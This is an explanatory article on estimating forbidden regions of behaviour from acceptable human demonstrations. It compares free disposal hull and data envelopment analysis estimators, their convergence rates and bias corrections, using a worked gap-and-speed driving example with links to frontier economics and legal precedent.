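# Which human demonstrations most sharpen an AI's estimate of forbidden regions

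## The problem: finding a limit from examples that respect it

Learning constraints from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses records of people carrying out tasks acceptably to estimate the limits they kept to. Engineers use it because writing the limits down by hand is hard. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) give the example of an autonomous car, which must avoid collisions, drive legally and keep clear of accident scenes whatever its task. They argue that programming every such rule into a robot in advance can be impractical.

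The records usually contain only good behaviour, since recording a violation means that somebody has to commit one. Some methods train on data from controllers that may have broken the limit, but such data can be difficult or unsafe to collect in the real world (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*). The learner must therefore work out where the limit is from examples that stay within it. Some examples help with this much more than others, so in practice we need to know which ones to collect.

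A *demonstration* is a recorded example of behaviour that a person performed or endorsed as acceptable. The learner describes every demonstration by the same d measured quantities, or features, so each one is a point in a d-dimensional *feature space*. The *acceptable set* is all the points that people would accept, including the many that nobody has demonstrated. Everything outside it is the *forbidden region*, and the boundary between the two is the *frontier*. An *edge demonstration* is an acceptable demonstration on or very close to the frontier. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats driving this way, with an example where drivers take different routes and have different tastes but share limits such as keeping a proper distance from other cars.

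### Gap and speed

Two features are enough for an example that one can work by hand. A driver follows another car at a gap x and a speed y, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. People accept the pair (x, y) when

y ≤ √x.

A gap of 0.04 allows speeds up to 0.2, and a gap of 0.64 allows speeds up to 0.8. The square root roughly reflects the physics, since braking distance grows with the square of speed. The acceptable set is the area under the curve, which is two thirds of the unit square. The point x = 0.25 is convenient for testing any estimate. The true limit there is 0.5, and the slope of the frontier, 1/(2√x), is exactly 1, so a small increase in the gap raises the speed limit by about the same amount.

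The learner does not know the curve. It has a list of pairs, all of them on or under it.

### Why the learner has to assume a shape

If the list holds a hundred pairs, they fit the true limit, but they would fit equally well if people accepted every combination of gap and speed, or only those hundred. Computer scientists call this positive-only learning. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes the general difficulty, which is that the examples show some points to be acceptable but give no information about the region beyond them, where the learner must still avoid mistakes. The paper quotes Leslie Valiant, the founder of the modern theory of learning from examples, who wrote of elephants that "we may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants".

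Knowing how the demonstrators chose their examples would help somewhat. If people accepted every possible pair and the demonstrators picked uniformly at random, the chance of all hundred pairs landing under the curve would be (2/3)^100, less than three in a billion billion, so the learner could rule out that possibility. It still could not rule out that only those hundred points are acceptable, which fits the data perfectly. Real drivers also do not pick at random. A driver who never exceeds 0.4 at a gap of 0.25 may be obeying a limit of 0.4 or may just be cautious, and the learner cannot tell which from the record unless it also knows what the driver was trying to achieve.

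Something has to connect the points that people have demonstrated to the points they have not. In a survey of the statistics, Brunel (2017), in *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets*, separates two kinds of assumption that can do so. Smoothness assumptions put numerical bounds on how sharply a boundary may bend, and the practitioner seldom knows the right numbers. Shape constraints are qualitative and usually need no such numbers. Two of them matter most for estimating frontiers:

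- *Free disposal*: any behaviour at least as safe on every feature as an acceptable one is also acceptable. If people accept (0.2, 0.4), they also accept (0.25, 0.4), which has the same speed and a longer gap.
- *Convexity*: the acceptable set contains every mixture, or weighted average, of its points. If people accept (0.1, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), they also accept the halfway point (0.25, 0.45).

Free disposal alone leads to an estimator called the free disposal hull (FDH), and adding convexity leads to data envelopment analysis (DEA).

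The example satisfies both. A longer gap or a lower speed is always safer in the example, and because the square-root curve bends downward, a straight line between two acceptable pairs never rises above the curve. On real roads, free disposal can fail for speed, because driving very slowly on a clear motorway is dangerous.

### Two errors, one of them avoidable

An estimate of the acceptable set can be wrong in two ways. *Over-forbidding* means treating acceptable behaviour as forbidden, so the car in the example drives more slowly than it needs to. *Over-permitting* means treating forbidden behaviour as acceptable, so the car cannot stop in time.

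A learner can avoid over-permitting entirely by permitting only the points shared by every set that has the assumed shape and contains all the demonstrations. If the assumed shape is right and no demonstration is a mistake, the true acceptable set is one of these sets, so every shared point lies inside it. Ben-David and colleagues call the shared points the closure of the sample.

For convex sets, the closure is the smallest convex set containing the data, because the intersection of convex sets is convex. The same holds for sets with free disposal, and *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) lists axis-aligned rectangles as another family with this property.

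The closure's only errors are therefore to forbid things that are allowed. Given only the demonstrations (0.1, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), a learner that assumes both free disposal and convexity would estimate a speed limit of 0.45 at x = 0.25. The true limit is 0.5, so the learner would wrongly forbid the speeds in between. Further correct demonstrations can raise the estimate towards 0.5 but never past it. The learner also cannot allow more without taking a risk. In the setting of Lindner and colleagues, where convexity is the only shape assumption, any way of driving outside the convex hull of the demonstrations breaks some set of limits under which every demonstration would still have been the best available choice.

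Other estimators give up this guarantee to cover more of the allowed region. One, which Devroye and Wise introduced in 1980 and Brunel describes, is the union of small balls drawn around each data point. If a demonstration lies on the limit at (0.25, 0.5), a ball of radius 0.05 around it allows a speed of 0.54 at that gap, which is over the limit. Statisticians have also considered inflating the convex hull because it always falls short, but an inflated hull can overshoot too. The algorithm in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) explicitly balances conservatism against high-reward behaviour that may include unsafe steps.

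The guarantee also requires accurate data. If someone records a tailgater with a gap of 0.25 and a speed of 0.7 as acceptable, free disposal makes the estimate allow that speed at every longer gap too. This is wrong for gaps below 0.49, the shortest gap at which a speed of 0.7 is acceptable.

### Measuring the error, and how fast it shrinks

Statisticians mostly use two measures of how far an estimated set is from the true one. When the estimate lies inside the true set, the largest distance (Hausdorff distance) is the distance from the estimate to the acceptable point farthest from it, and the missing volume (Nikodym distance) is the volume of acceptable behaviour that the estimate leaves out. With two features, this volume is an area.

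Largest distance and missing volume can give quite different comparisons between estimates. If one estimate is perfect except that it forbids every gap shorter than 0.01, and another sets the speed limit 0.01 too low at every gap, the largest distance is 0.01 for both. The missing volume, here an area, is about 0.0007 for the first and 0.01 for the second, fifteen times as much. Largest distance suits a designer who worries about the worst-served case, while missing volume suits one who cares how much useful behaviour the system loses overall. Work on firms often uses a more local measure, the shortfall at one chosen input. In the driving example, the shortfall at x = 0.25 is 0.5 minus the estimated limit there.

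The *convergence rate* describes how fast the error shrinks as the number n of demonstrations grows. It takes the form of a power of n. An error that shrinks like n^(-1/2) is roughly a constant divided by the square root of n, and one that shrinks like n^(-1/3) is a constant divided by the cube root. With both constants set to 1:

| Demonstrations n | n^(-1/2) | n^(-1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.215 |
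| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

At the first rate, halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. At the second rate, the same reductions take eight times and a thousand times as many. When people have to produce every demonstration, that difference can decide whether a project is feasible.

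A rate leaves out the constant, though, and for small samples the constant can matter more than the rate. If the slower method's constant were a third of the faster one's, the slower method would remain more accurate until n reached 729. Theorists also tend to quote the rate for the hardest set in a class, which *Adaptive estimation of convex and polytopal support* (2013) calls the minimax rate, so a particular frontier may be easier to learn than that rate suggests.

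More important for anyone choosing demonstrations, any rate for these estimators depends on an assumption about where the examples fall. This follows from a classical theorem that Ben-David and colleagues restate. The theorem covers families of sets in which the overlap of any two members is also a member. For such a family, a learner can guarantee accuracy for every possible distribution of examples only if the family has a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many points its members can split into "in" and "out" in every possible way.

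Neither free disposal nor convexity passes this test, as the driving example shows. The curve y = √x can hold any number of points, each with a longer gap and a higher speed than the one before, so free disposal never extends acceptance from one to another. Because the curve bends, mixtures of some points never reach the others. Any subset of the points could therefore be the acceptable ones, and a learner that has seen half of them has no information about whether the other half are acceptable. No fixed number of demonstrations is enough for every distribution. A statistical guarantee becomes possible with an assumption about how densely the examples fill the region near the frontier.

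### Firms and drivers

The tools for this problem come from economics and statistics. In 1957 the Cambridge economist Michael Farrell wanted to measure how efficiently a firm turns inputs into output, which required knowing the best that any firm could do. Nobody observes that limit directly. *Recent Developments in Frontier Modelling and Efficiency Measurement* (Coelli, 1995) describes a frontier as a "bounding function" and notes that most empirical economics had instead fitted lines through the middle of the data. Farrell proposed, among other methods, fitting a convex curve made of straight pieces around the observed firms so that none lay beyond it. He tried his methods on agricultural data for 48 American states. *Farrell Revisited* (Førsund, Kittelsen and Krivonozhko, 2007) reports that a discussant named Hoffman suggested computing the curve by linear programming, and that Farrell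 took up the idea in 1962. The method became widely known as data envelopment analysis after a 1978 paper by Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes. By the early 2000s, regulators of public utilities and the World Health Organization were using Farrell's ideas, according to *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement* (Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell, 2004).

Statisticians separately studied the problem of recovering an unknown region from random points inside it, which they call support estimation. In 1963 and 1964 Rényi and Sulanke calculated how much of a region's area in the plane the convex hull of random points misses on average. According to *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation* (2017), Korostelev and Tsybakov later proved that for convex regions the hull's error shrinks at the best possible rate, whether measured by largest distance or by missing volume.

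The economists' definitions apply almost unchanged to the driving example. Daouia, Florens and Simar (2010), in *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory*, start from a production set, which contains every pair (x, y) such that inputs x can produce output y. Its frontier φ(x) is the largest output that inputs x can produce. Free disposal means that a firm able to produce y from x can also produce less from x, or use more input to produce y. In the driving example, the input is the gap, the output is speed, and φ(x) is √x. A fully efficient firm corresponds to a driver going exactly as fast as the gap allows.

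These theorems are about firms, so applying them to demonstrations is an inference. It is reasonable where a proof uses only the shape of the set and independent draws from it, but a thousand readings from one motorway trip are not a thousand independent demonstrations. Drivers also lack the competitive pressure that can push firms towards the frontier. Kneip, Simar and Wilson (2006), in *Asymptotics and Consistent Bootstraps for DEA Estimators in Non-parametric Frontier Models*, note that in perfectly competitive markets economic theory expects firms inside the frontier to go out of business eventually, and their statistical model assumes a non-negligible chance of observing firms close to the frontier. Most drivers may keep well below the highest speed that others would tolerate, which would leave almost no demonstrations in the part of feature space where the learner most needs data.

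## The free disposal hull: assuming only that safer is always allowed

Free disposal turns every demonstration into a region of acceptable behaviour. If people accept a speed of 0.35 at a gap of 0.16, they also accept any speed up to 0.35 at any gap of 0.16 or more. On a graph with gap on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis, these points form a rectangle that extends down and to the right from the demonstration. The free disposal hull (FDH) is the union of these rectangles. Park, Simar and Weiner (2000), in *The FDH Estimator for Productivity Efficiency Scores*, define it as the smallest free disposal set containing all the observations. It is therefore the closure of the sample under free disposal, and like any closure it permits nothing forbidden as long as the demonstrations are acceptable and the assumption holds.

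The general definition sorts the d features into two groups. The p *inputs* are features for which a larger value is safer, like the gap, and the q *outputs* are features for which a smaller value is safer, like the speed. Given demonstrations (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ), the hull contains a point (x, y) when at least one demonstration i has

Xᵢ ≤ x and Yᵢ ≥ y

on every input and every output. With a single output, the estimated limit at x is the largest Yᵢ among the demonstrations with Xᵢ ≤ x. In the driving example, this is the highest speed that anyone demonstrated at a gap no longer than x.

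Deprins, Simar and Tulkens proposed the estimator in 1984. According to Simar and Wilson's *Statistical Approaches for Nonparametric Frontier Models* (2013), the economist Sydney Afriat had used a similar idea in 1972, but only for a single output.

### A staircase from five demonstrations

Suppose the learner has five demonstrations, written as (gap, speed): A is (0.04, 0.15), B is (0.16, 0.35), C is (0.20, 0.30), D is (0.36, 0.55) and E is (0.64, 0.70). All five lie under the true limit √x. The learner moves from short gaps to long ones and keeps track of the highest speed so far:

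| Gap | Estimated limit | Set by | True limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.04 | nothing permitted | – | 0 to 0.20 |
| 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.15 | A | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 0.16 to 0.36 | 0.35 | B | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.55 | D | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 0.64 to 1 | 0.70 | E | 0.80 to 1 |

The estimate is a staircase under the curve. On each step the error grows as the gap gets longer, until the next demonstration raises the estimate. C has no effect, because B was faster at a shorter gap. (Economists say that B *dominates* C.) At x = 0.25 the estimate is 0.35, which is 0.15 below the true limit. D doesn't help there, even though its gap is not much longer, because a speed that is fine at 0.36 may be too fast at 0.25, as D's speed is.

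### How fast the staircase approaches the curve

Park and colleagues point out that early users of the method treated the hull as the true set. In the 1990s, statisticians began to treat it as an estimate with some error. A short calculation gives the size of that error.

The estimate at x = 0.25 falls short by more than s exactly when no demonstration has a gap of 0.25 or less and a speed above 0.5 − s. The acceptable points that meet both conditions fill a small, nearly triangular region whose top corner is at (0.25, 0.5). The region is s tall and, because the frontier has slope 1 there, about s wide, so its area is about s²/2.

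Now suppose that the demonstrations are independent and uniform over the acceptable set, which has area 2/3. Each one has a chance of about (s²/2)/(2/3) = 3s²/4 of landing in the region. The chance that all n miss it is

(1 − 3s²/4)ⁿ ≈ exp(−3ns²/4).

For any fixed s, this chance goes to zero as n grows, so the estimate converges to the true limit, a property called *consistency*. The chance depends on n and s only through ns², so four times as many demonstrations halve the typical shortfall, and the convergence rate is n^(-1/2).

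With more features the argument is the same, but the region has d = p + q sides that all shrink in proportion to s. Its volume is proportional to s^d, and the rate becomes n^(-1/d). Park and colleagues proved this for any number of inputs and outputs. Halving the error takes 2^d times as many demonstrations, or four times as many with two features and 32 times as many with five. Their result assumes that the density of the data jumps from a positive value to zero at the frontier. If demonstrations thin out towards the frontier, the region holds fewer of them and learning is slower.

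The exponential expression above is an example of a *Weibull distribution*, a standard law for the largest or smallest value in a sample. If the chance of landing in the region is ℓs^d for small s, the chance of a shortfall above s approaches exp(−nℓs^d). Daouia and colleagues give the average error for a single output. When the density jumps at the frontier, their formula reduces to

mean shortfall ≈ Γ(1 + 1/d) / (nℓ)^(1/d),

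where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In the driving example d is 2, ℓ is 3/4 and Γ(1.5) is about 0.886, so the mean shortfall at x = 0.25 is about 1.02/√n. That is 0.10 with 100 demonstrations. Getting it down to 0.01 takes about 10,500.

The formula is an approximation for large samples. The region is not quite a triangle, and the exact chance of landing in it is 3s²/4 − s³/2. Using the exact chance raises the mean shortfall at n = 100 from 0.102 to 0.107. About 7% of samples of that size leave a shortfall above 0.2.

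We can check the formula against a simulation by Daouia and colleagues, who drew 2,000 samples of 5,000 points each, uniformly over the triangle under the line y = x. For this triangle, the formula predicts a mean shortfall of 0.0125. The simulated means were 0.0126 at x = 0.25 and x = 0.5, and 0.0127 at x = 1. The estimate at x = 0.25 used only 312 points on average, since the rest had larger inputs, while the estimate at x = 1 used all 5,000. The accuracy was nearly the same because only points in a small region next to the frontier affect the estimate, and that region was the same size in both places.

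Where the frontier rises steeply, the triangle is narrow and demonstrations seldom land in it. In the driving example, the slope is 2.5 at a gap of 0.04 and 0.625 at a gap of 0.64, so the mean shortfalls are about 1.62/√n and 0.81/√n, respectively. With 10,000 demonstrations, the learner loses on average 8% of the permitted speed at the short gap and 1% at the long one. Over all gaps together, the missing area is about 0.96/√n, or about 1.4% of the acceptable set with the same 10,000 demonstrations.

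Where the frontier is flat, the region is a wide strip instead of a triangle, and the shortfall shrinks like 1/n. Kneip, Simar and Wilson (2015), in *When Bias Kills the Variance*, rule out flat stretches to get the standard rate.

Korostelev and colleagues showed in 1995 that the hull's missing volume shrinks at the best possible rate if the frontier is assumed only to satisfy free disposal. Their result, described in Simar and Wilson's 2013 survey, covers one input and any number of outputs. They also showed that the hull is the maximum likelihood estimate when the data are uniform. A uniform density over a set of area A equals 1/A, so the set that makes the data most probable is the smallest one allowed, which is the hull.

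Applying these results about firms to drivers is, again, an inference.

### Adding back the shortfall

The hull always falls short, so its errors at different gaps do not cancel out. Kneip and colleagues found that, in average efficiency scores across many firms, this bias can outweigh the random variation. Ordinary confidence intervals then centre on the wrong value. In the simulation by Daouia and colleagues, bias accounts for more than three quarters of the hull's mean squared error at x = 0.25.

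One remedy is to estimate the expected shortfall and add it to the limit. *A bias corrected nonparametric envelopment estimator of frontiers* (Badin and Simar, 2004) builds such a correction from the ranked observations, and in the paper's simulations it significantly reduced both the bias and the mean squared error. Daouia and colleagues tested another correction, giving it the right convergence rate in advance. It cut the bias at x = 0.25 from 0.0126 to less than 0.001 but raised the mean squared error by about 40%.

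For an economist measuring a firm's efficiency, an estimate slightly too high is no worse than one slightly too low, but a speed limit that is too high is worse than one that is too low. If the learner in the driving example adds back the expected shortfall of 1.02/√n, the corrected limit is too high whenever the actual shortfall was smaller than average, which happens in 54% of large samples under the Weibull law. The correction removes the guarantee against over-permitting and allows speeds that nobody has demonstrated at that gap or any shorter one.

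A more cautious designer could add less. To limit the chance of over-permitting to 5% at x = 0.25, the learner can add only about 0.26/√n, a quarter of the expected shortfall. With 100 demonstrations, this raises the limit by about 0.026.

Even that figure depends on knowing how dense the demonstrations are near the limit. If they were four times as dense there as uniform sampling implies, the true mean shortfall would be only 0.51/√n, and a learner that still added 1.02/√n would set the limit too high in 96% of samples. Demonstrations close to the limit make the plain hull more accurate, but they make this correction more dangerous if the learner does not account for them.

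The learner could try to estimate the right correction from the data, but the usual tool, the bootstrap, fails here. It draws new samples with replacement from the original one to see how much the estimate varies. A resample of the same size includes the demonstration that sets the limit about 63% of the time, and the estimate then doesn't change. Simar and Wilson report in the 2013 survey that drawing smaller subsamples works, although choosing their size is delicate.

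Another method estimates the shortfall by comparing estimates from half of the sample with the estimate from the whole. *Improving Finite Sample Approximation by Central Limit Theorems* (Simar and Zelenyuk, 2020) describes it for average efficiency scores. If the expected shortfall shrinks at a rate of n^(-1/2), halving the sample multiplies it by √2, or about 1.41. The average estimate from half-samples is therefore lower than the full estimate by about 41% of the full-sample shortfall, and dividing the difference by 0.41 recovers that shortfall. With 100 uniform demonstrations in the driving example, the expected shortfalls at x = 0.25 are 0.145 for half the sample and 0.102 for all of it. The difference is 0.042, and dividing it by 0.41 gives 0.102. The result would be much noisier for a single gap in a single dataset than for an average over many.

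Jeong and Simar (2006) proposed a gentler adjustment, which joins the corners of the staircase with straight lines. Simar and Wilson (2026), in *Nonparametric Models of Production*, report that this converges at the same rate as the ordinary hull but has less bias and variance in simulations. In the five-point example, a line from B to D raises the estimate at x = 0.25 from 0.35 to 0.44. The line stays within allowed behaviour because the true frontier bends downward. If the frontier rose in sudden jumps, the line would pass through forbidden behaviour.

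### When slower is not safer

Free disposal is a fairly weak assumption for firms. It means that wasting resources is always possible, even if it makes no economic sense (Simar and Wilson, 2013). When applied to human behaviour, it is a claim about what people would accept, and it fails for any feature that is good only in moderation.

Suppose people on a clear motorway also reject speeds below 0.3. The acceptable set is then the band between 0.3 and √x, which starts at a gap of 0.09. After a single demonstration of a speed of 0.6 at a gap of 0.5, the hull permits stopping dead in the lane at that gap. As demonstrations accumulate, the hull fills the whole area under the curve from 0.09 onwards. That area is 0.649, and 0.273 of it lies below the minimum speed, so 42% of what the learner permits is forbidden. More data cannot fix this, because new demonstrations can only enlarge the hull.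 Simar and Wilson warn in their 2026 survey that wrong assumptions lead to inconsistent estimates and misleading conclusions.

A designer can sometimes fix the problem by adding a feature, such as the gap between the car's speed and that of faster surrounding traffic, where a smaller gap is safer. If the traffic is moving at 0.5, a stationary car has a gap of 0.5, and the hull forbids this until somebody demonstrates a gap at least that large. But adding a third feature generally slows the convergence rate from n^(-1/2) to n^(-1/3).

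The designer has to notice the problem first, and acceptable demonstrations alone will never reveal it, because the hull always contains all of them.

### The same rule in case law

Legal theorists have studied nearly the same rule as a model of precedent. An *a fortiori* argument holds that if a court decided one case for the plaintiff, it should do the same in any case that is at least as strong. The philosopher John Horty formalised this as the *result model*, first for yes-or-no facts and in 2019 for facts with ordered values. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the model with judgments about the risk of reoffending. If a judge has rated a 30-year-old with five earlier offences as high risk, the model requires the same rating for a 24-year-old with ten. The rule applies only when the new case is at least as strong on every dimension,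 which is the legal counterpart of free disposal.

The corners of the staircase also have a legal counterpart, the *landmark*, which is Van Woerkom and colleagues' term for a case that sets a new precedent relative to the others. In the driving example, B is a landmark and C is not. They applied the model to data from COMPAS, a program used across the United States to predict reoffending, and found that a relatively small number of landmarks determined the outcome of almost all the other cases.

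Courts have one large advantage over a learner that sees only acceptable behaviour, because their precedents include decisions for both plaintiffs and defendants. Those precedents force a decision for the plaintiff in some new cases and for the defendant in others, and they leave the rest open. If the learner is cautious, it has to forbid everything that a court would leave open.

Decisions on both sides can also reveal a bad assumption. In an example from van Woerkom and colleagues, a 40-year-old with three earlier offences is high risk but a 35-year-old with five is low risk, which is a conflict under the model. *Inconsistent* precedents like these can leave a later case with no answer. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one precedent favours the plaintiff and another favours the defendant. A conflict can come from a mistaken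 decision, or from the model having the direction of a feature wrong. On the motorway, a single record of people objecting to a car driving at 0.05 with a gap of 0.5 would conflict with the accepted speed of 0.6 at the same gap.

The legal model also shares the weakness of free disposal, because it assumes that each feature always favors the same outcome, whatever the values of the others. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat an example from Prakken and Sartor, in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging but together may be a reason to go. Similarly, slowing down is safer in fog but can be dangerous on a clear road.

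*A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, 2025) acknowledges that it is disputed how well the result model describes what courts do. Horty also proposed a richer *reason model*, in which the court states which of the favourable facts were enough for its decision. Van Woerkom shows that this amounts to recording the case without the other favourable facts, so the precedent covers more new cases. Something similar should work for demonstrations, though this is an inference. If a driver shows an acceptable speed on a dry road and explains that the dry surface made no difference, the learner can extend the demonstration to wet roads without seeing one on a wet road. If the driver is wrong about that, the learner will allow too much on every wet road.

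## Data envelopment analysis: what assuming convexity adds

Data envelopment analysis (DEA) starts from the free disposal hull and adds every weighted average of the points in it. To find the speed limit at a gap x, the learner gives each demonstration a weight and looks for the weights that produce the highest average speed, as long as the average gap is no longer than x. In symbols, it chooses w₁, …, wₙ to

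maximise w₁Y₁ + … + wₙYₙ

subject to w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ ≤ x, w₁ + … + wₙ = 1 and every wᵢ ≥ 0.

This is a linear program because the weights enter only through sums, so standard software solves it quickly. If each weight had to be 0 or 1, only one demonstration could count at a time, and the answer would be the FDH estimate.

For the five demonstrations used for the staircase, the FDH estimate at x = 0.25 is 0.35, set by B, because D's gap of 0.36 is too long. DEA can still use D by averaging it with B. A weight of 0.55 on B and 0.45 on D gives an average gap of 0.55 × 0.16 + 0.45 × 0.36 = 0.25 and an average speed of 0.55 × 0.35 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.44. No other weights do better, because all five demonstrations, and therefore all their averages, lie on or below the line through B and D, y = x + 0.19, which is at 0.44 when the gap is 0.25. DEA reduces the shortfall from the true limit of 0.5 from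 0.15 to 0.06.

Over the whole graph, DEA adds three triangles above the staircase, under the lines from A to B, B to D and D to E. Their total area is 0.053, which reduces the missing area from 0.173 to 0.120. Beyond E, both estimates stay at 0.70. C still has no effect.

Jeong and Simar's adjusted staircase would look the same here, but only because every corner lies above the line between its neighbours. If B's speed were 0.25, their line would still go through B, while the DEA line would run straight from A to D, passing above B.

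The DEA estimate is the smallest set that contains the sample and satisfies both convexity and free disposal. If the acceptable set also satisfies both, it contains the whole estimate, so the estimate still includes nothing forbidden.

### Why the error shrinks faster

DEA is more accurate than FDH because a smooth curve stays very close to a short chord. The straight line between the points of √x at x = 0.15 and x = 0.35 passes 0.0105 below the curve at x = 0.25. If the end points move in to 0.20 and 0.30, the line passes 0.0025 below, about a quarter as much. In general, end points at a distance h on either side leave an error proportional to h², while a single FDH step of width h leaves an error proportional to h.

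To benefit from this, the learner needs demonstrations within about h of the target on both sides. They must also lie within about h² of the frontier, or their own shortfalls would outweigh the error from the curve. With d features, a region of this kind has d − 1 sides proportional to h and one side proportional to h², so its volume is proportional to h^(d+1). Among n demonstrations, the region will typically contain one once h is about n^(-1/(d+1)). The error is of order h², so the convergence rate is

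n^(-2/(d+1)), or n^(-2/(p+q+1)) with p inputs and q outputs.

Kneip, Park and Simar (1998), in *A Note on the Convergence of Nonparametric DEA Estimators*, showed how the speed of convergence depends on the smoothness of the frontier and the number of inputs and outputs. The rate above requires a frontier that is twice differentiable and a density of demonstrations that stays positive up to it. Kneip and colleagues' 2006 paper also assumed that the set is strictly convex, meaning its frontier has no straight stretches. Only nearby demonstrations affect the estimate on a curved frontier, but demonstrations very far from the target can determine it on a straight one.

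For two features, a local version of Rényi and Sulanke's calculation supplies the constant. If k is the size of the frontier's second derivative and A is the area of the acceptable set, then with uniform demonstrations

mean shortfall ≈ 0.90 × (2k/3)^(1/3) × (A/n)^(2/3).

At x = 0.25 in the driving example, k is 2 and A is 2/3, so the mean shortfall is about 0.76/n^(2/3). With 100 demonstrations, that is about 0.04, compared with 0.10 for the FDH. Reducing it to 0.01 takes fewer than 700 demonstrations, versus about 10,500 for the FDH.

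### Constant and variable returns to scale

Many drivers learn to stay two seconds behind the car in front. At twice the speed, this rule requires twice the distance. An acceptable set like this has *constant returns to scale*, which means that if people accept a pair, they also accept it with both numbers multiplied by any positive factor. The linear program above does not require this, so economists say it allows *variable returns*. In the earlier driving example, doubling the gap raises the speed limit by only 41%.

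To impose constant returns, the learner drops the condition that the weights add up to 1. With one input and one output, the estimated limit is then x times the highest ratio of speed to gap in the data. Among the five demonstrations, A has the highest ratio, 3.75, so the estimate at x = 0.25 is 0.94, almost twice the true limit.

The assumption would be correct if the designer had recorded the square of the speed, because y ≤ √x is equivalent to y² ≤ x. D has the highest ratio of squared speed to gap, 0.84, which gives a speed limit of 0.46 at x = 0.25. This is below the true limit of 0.5 and slightly closer to it than the 0.44 from ordinary DEA. The advantage becomes much larger with more data. When demonstrations are uniform over the acceptable set, y/√x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the largest of n such values falls short of 1 by 1/(n + 1) on average. The mean shortfall in the speed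 limit at x = 0.25 is half of that, or about 0.005 with 100 demonstrations.

Park, Jeong and Simar (2010) proved in *Asymptotic Distribution of Conical-Hull Estimators of Directional Edges* that the rate under constant returns is n^(-2/(p+q)). The learner can scale any demonstration up or down until it is near the target, so one of the d directions no longer matters. The suitable region loses one side of length h, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

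The table shows how many times as many demonstrations each estimator needs to halve its error.

| Features d | FDH | DEA, variable returns | DEA, constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 | 32 |

A designer who suspects constant returns has little reason to impose them. When returns are constant, the ordinary program also reaches the faster rate, according to the 2013 survey by Simar and Wilson. Its error will usually be somewhat larger, but it avoids mistakes like the limit of 0.94. The designer may do better to choose features that make the frontier nearly proportional, such as squared speed, and then use the ordinary program.

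Constant returns do not require convexity either. The 2026 survey by Simar and Wilson describes an estimator that scales the free disposal hull (FDH) up and down without averaging any points. Under constant returns, it converges at rate n^(-1/(d-1)), so with three features its rate is n^(-1/2), compared with n^(-1/3) for the plain FDH.

### Could another method learn faster?

The FDH has the best rate that any method can guarantee under free disposal alone. Korostelev, Simar and Tsybakov (1995), in *On Estimation Of Monotone And Convex Boundaries*, proved that if the set is also convex, no estimator can guarantee a better rate than DEA's n^(-2/(d+1)) for the missing volume (strictly, the volume on which the estimate and the true set disagree). Both results cover a single input.

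Applying this result to demonstrations is an inference. It implies that a more elaborate learner with the same random, accepted examples and the same assumptions cannot guarantee a faster rate than DEA across all convex frontiers. A neural network might still do better on some of them. To guarantee a faster rate on all of them, a designer has to assume more about the frontier or collect more informative demonstrations.

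An estimator with the best possible rate can still be improved by a constant factor. A companion paper, *Efficient Estimation of Monotone Boundaries* (Korostelev, Simar and Tsybakov, 1995), proposes an enlarged version of the FDH that has the best possible constant as well as the best rate in large samples, when the data are uniform and error is measured by largest distance. Enlarging the hull lowers this error by balancing mistakes on both sides of the frontier, but the learner then permits some forbidden behaviour.

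Estimating how much acceptable behaviour DEA leaves out is easier than finding where that behaviour is. If the learner removes one demonstration and recomputes the estimate, the removed demonstration falls outside the new estimate only if it was a corner of the old one. The share of demonstrations that are corners therefore estimates the chance that the next acceptable demonstration from the same source will fall outside. If 20 out of 1,000 are corners, the learner will wrongly forbid about 2% of what these drivers do. Statisticians use related ideas to estimate volume. *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation* explains why: the volume of the best set estimate is not necessarily the best estimate of the volume.

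### Intervals for one gap and averages over many drivers

A designer may also want to know how far above the estimate the true limit could be at a particular gap. The ordinary bootstrap fails for DEA as it does for the FDH, but Kneip and colleagues proved that two alternatives work in large samples. One smooths both the data and the estimated frontier before resampling. The other draws subsamples much smaller than the original sample and rescales the results.

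Suppose there are 1,000 demonstrations with two features, and estimates from subsamples of 100 are on average 0.05 below the estimate from all 1,000. Errors shrink like n^(-2/3), so a sample ten times as large should have an error about 0.22 times as large. The true limit is therefore probably about 0.01 above the estimate from all 1,000. Scaling the spread of the subsample estimates in the same way gives an interval for the limit.

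In simulations by Kneip and colleagues, a poorly chosen subsample size could make the intervals badly wrong, and they knew of no reliable way to choose the size. A later method, described in Simar and Wilson's 2013 survey, tries a range of sizes and picks the one around which the results change least. It worked well in simulations with samples of moderate size.

As with the FDH, a learner that must avoid over-permitting cannot treat such an interval as permission to drive faster, but it can use the interval to judge where another demonstration would help.

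Estimating the limit too low also distorts averages over many drivers. Economists give each firm an *efficiency score*, which in the output direction is the factor by which it could increase all its outputs with the same inputs. Under the five-point estimate, a driver doing 0.33 at a gap of 0.25 has a score of 0.44/0.33, or 1.33, and so could apparently go a third faster. The true score is 0.50/0.33, or 1.52. A designer who used the average score to judge whether a group of drivers gets near the limit would therefore overestimate how close they get.

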